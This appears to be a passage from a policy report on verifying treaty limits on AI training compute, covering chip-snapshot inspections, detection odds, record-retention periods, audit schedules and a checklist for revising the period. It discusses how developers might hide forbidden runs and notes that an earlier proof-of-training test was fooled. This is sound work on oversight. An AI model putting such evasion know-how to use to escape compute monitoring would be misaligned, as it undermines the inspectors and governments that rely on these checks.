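Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model with twice that much compute. Only snapshots from the second half of the run can prove a violation, because before then the developer could still have stopped at the limit. This is why Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit.

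The second half takes about 116,000 chip-days at the chips' full speed, which Shavit assumes. The developer could finish it in 30 days with 3,858 chips, or 3.9% of its stock. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of saving at least one during those 30 days. Each chip the inspectors examine then has a 3.7% chance of exposing the run, and they need to examine 62 chips for a 90% chance of catching it.

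That comes to about 750 chips a year, or less than 1% of the developer's stock. Shavit's table gives 771 a year for a run of almost the same size. In real training, chips operate well below full speed, so the run would occupy more of them and be easier to detect.

Shavit's worldwide estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere would take roughly 232,000 chip examinations a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, about 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate treats all developers as one because several companies could each contribute a few chips to a shared run.

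### Run length and the inspection interval

A developer might try to hide a forbidden run by using fewer chips for longer. If the second half of the run takes 300 days instead of 30, it needs only 386 chips, so each inspection is less likely to find one of them. But the inspectors come ten times during the run, so the chance of catching it falls only from 90.1% to 89.7%. Shavit found that even a run 100 times longer would reduce the chance by less than 5%.

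Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either. The total number of snapshots stays the same, but they are spread over more chips, so a random sample is more likely to include one.

By the same formula, switching from monthly to weekly inspections in this example would raise the number of chip examinations from 750 to about 1,430 a year. There would be about four times as many visits, but each would examine only about 27 chips. The total would still nearly double because a chip has only a 50% chance of saving a snapshot in a given week.

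All of this assumes that a chip keeps its hashes until the next inspection. If it deleted them after a week and inspections were monthly, inspectors would find no hashes from a run that ended eight days before their visit. The chip therefore needs to keep its hashes for at least one inspection interval. Shavit notes that detection can take one extra interval if the end of the run doesn't line up with the schedule, so with monthly inspections, keeping the hashes for 60 days would be safer.

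Sixty days is shorter than any of the four worked cases requires because the inspector only has to detect a forbidden run, and one incriminating snapshot is enough for that. Tracing a model's origin requires records from its entire training history.

The developer also has to keep the training transcripts until the inspectors have checked them. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so inspectors would choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, train from the first on the recorded data and see whether the result was close to the second. They can't do this if the developer has deleted either checkpoint. The K2-Horizon team usually kept a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so a single test would repeat about 1% of the run.

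This part of the scheme is the least certain. Researchers have found ways to fool an earlier version of the test, and Shavit describes a reliable one as an open problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, rates a registry of the transcripts themselves, with the checkpoints, data, settings and random seeds needed to repeat each run, as highly feasible in under a year.

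### Auditing before release

The formula assumes a single audit after release. If an auditor also secures records during development, the developer can delete the originals sooner. In the severe case, the difference is large:

| Audit schedule | Retention period needed |
|---|---|
| One audit, three months after release | 34 months |
| One audit a month after pretraining, another three months after release | 13 months |
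| Monthly audits that each take up to a month | 2 months |

In the second schedule, the developer has to keep the pretraining records for 9 + 1 = 10 months and the post-training records for 3 + 7 + 3 = 13 months. The year the base model sits unused no longer affects these periods, because the auditor already has the model's history. If the developer trained the base model further during that year, it would have to keep the records of that training for longer than 13 months.

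The third schedule works only if auditors take copies of all the records. Examining 62 random chips a month, as in Shavit's scheme, is enough to catch a large hidden run but doesn't preserve a model's full history. Auditors would also have to store the copies for years and keep them secret.

Several recent proposals would shorten the audit delay further:

- Baker and colleagues describe chips that regularly send out signed certificates of their work, which can include how much computation they did. A chip that received no confirmation in time would lose some of its functions. The inspector would then hold much of the evidence before training ended.
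- *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a power meter outside the chips. Training repeats the same steps over and over, which gives its power use a regular rhythm, even when a developer hides it among declared work for users. Over a long run, the method catches most hidden training within a day. A meter can tell an inspector when to demand records, but it can't show which weights the training produced.
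- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, expects that verification would need continuous monitoring on site until the technology matures. Otherwise, the chips would have to stay off.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an option that would have the opposite effect. The developer would keep the logs, like the black box on an aircraft, and inspectors would read them only after an incident. This is better for privacy, but nobody can set an upper limit on A. If the quick-release model caused an incident two years after its release, its first records would be at least 28 months old by then.

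### Published retention periods

The 2025 and 2026 papers on verifying chip use rarely give a specific retention period. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the only clear figure. It proposes a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later pick any hash and require the operator to produce the original data.

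Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed to keep a year of data from 100,000 chips serving users. The data would take up about 1,260 petabytes and fit on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They assumed one year for this calculation and don't argue that it is the right period. Elsewhere, they leave the retention period to the agreement between the parties.

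Keeping the data for three years at the same prices would cost about €67.5 million, still under 3% of the data centre's cost. These estimates are deliberately high because they assume the system sends and stores every token in its own message of about 200 bytes. Better packaging and compression could cut the volume by several orders of magnitude. But the estimates cover only traffic with users, not the checkpoints and data that an audit of training would need.

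Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, requires the operator to store the evidence "for as long as needed". An operator that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check. The auditor needs to check only a random sample. If 3,000 sampled records are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all the records are false. The operator still has to keep every record, because it can't know which ones the auditor will pick.

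Cankaya also gives a reason to keep records after a first audit. Inspectors could examine old data again with newer software, so a cheating developer would have to guess what future software might find. By that argument, the formula gives only the minimum period, and the best period could be much longer.

Two other papers do not specify a length. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use allocation logs and billing records to add up each customer's computation over an "audit period". A customer could avoid a limit by spreading its work over several cloud companies, so the companies would probably need to share information. They would also need to keep that information for the same length of time, or the total would be too low.

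*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) covers chains of AI tasks rather than chip logs, but it sets an explicit retention interval that starts when a record enters a shared ledger, not when someone signs it. If the interval started at signing, a record delayed by a network failure could arrive already expired. A retention rule for chip records has the same problem if a data centre is offline for a month and uploads its logs late. The simplest fix is to require that records be kept for a minimum time after upload as well as to a minimum age.

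Existing laws and company policies set retention periods, but for other kinds of records. Besides the six-month minimum for automatic logs, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that neither rule requires providers to keep the exact model version or its weights running for ten years. An auditor in year five could therefore have a full description of a model but be unable to test it.

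*Beyond Training* lists the retention periods for some company logs, and Cankaya mentions a US rule, withdrawn in May 2026, on recording network traffic at federal agencies. The last column of the table shows which of the four worked cases each period would cover on release day if it applied to training records.

| Records | Period | Cases covered on release day |
|---|---|---|
| Full network traffic at US agencies, strictest level of the former rule | 72 hours | None |
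| OpenAI's logs for detecting misuse | 30 days by default | None |
| Prompts that Google's filters flag as suspicious | 90 days | None |
| Audit logs on Google's Vertex AI | 30 to 400 days | None at 30 days; at 400, the first two and perhaps the DeepSeek chain |
| Automatic logs of high-risk systems in the EU | At least six months | Quick release |
| Data centre traffic in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate | One year | Quick release and GPT-4-like wait |
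| Technical documentation in the EU | Ten years from market entry | All four |

Most of the short periods are for finding misuse or intruders, and those investigations usually cover recent days or weeks. These periods are a poor guide for training records, which can be months old before the public knows that a model exists. The ten-year period shows that lawmakers accept long retention when the files are small.

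### A checklist for revising the period

A rule-maker can review the period once a year and whenever a developer reports a date outside the assumed range.

1. **Stop deletion during the review.** A longer period can't bring back deleted records. If a rule changes from one year to two on 1 January 2028, auditors won't have two full years of records until 1 January 2029.
2. **Compare P with the longest recent run.** Use the first and last day of pretraining, including interruptions. If only GPU-hours are available, add 50% to the computed length.
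3. **Find the oldest base model still in use.** Ask each developer when its pretraining began and whether more products will use it. If the base is older than the rule allows for, secure its records before the next release.
4. **Update Q and H together.** Check whether a published wait already includes post-training, and add any new delay for safety work or government tests.
5. **Measure A from real audits.** Count the days from general release until the auditor had the records, including any time spent on legal disputes. Use one of the slower audits, not the average.
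6. **Check the definition of a training history.** If the rule now covers synthetic data or teacher models, count from the first of that work instead of the start of pretraining.
7. **Recalculate individual models.** Add up the intervals for each recent model and compare the totals with the current period. Lengthen the period if any total comes within three months of it.
8. **Shorten the period only after a test.** Have an auditor reconstruct one model's history using only the archive and the records that would remain under the shorter period. If any stage is missing, keep the longer one.
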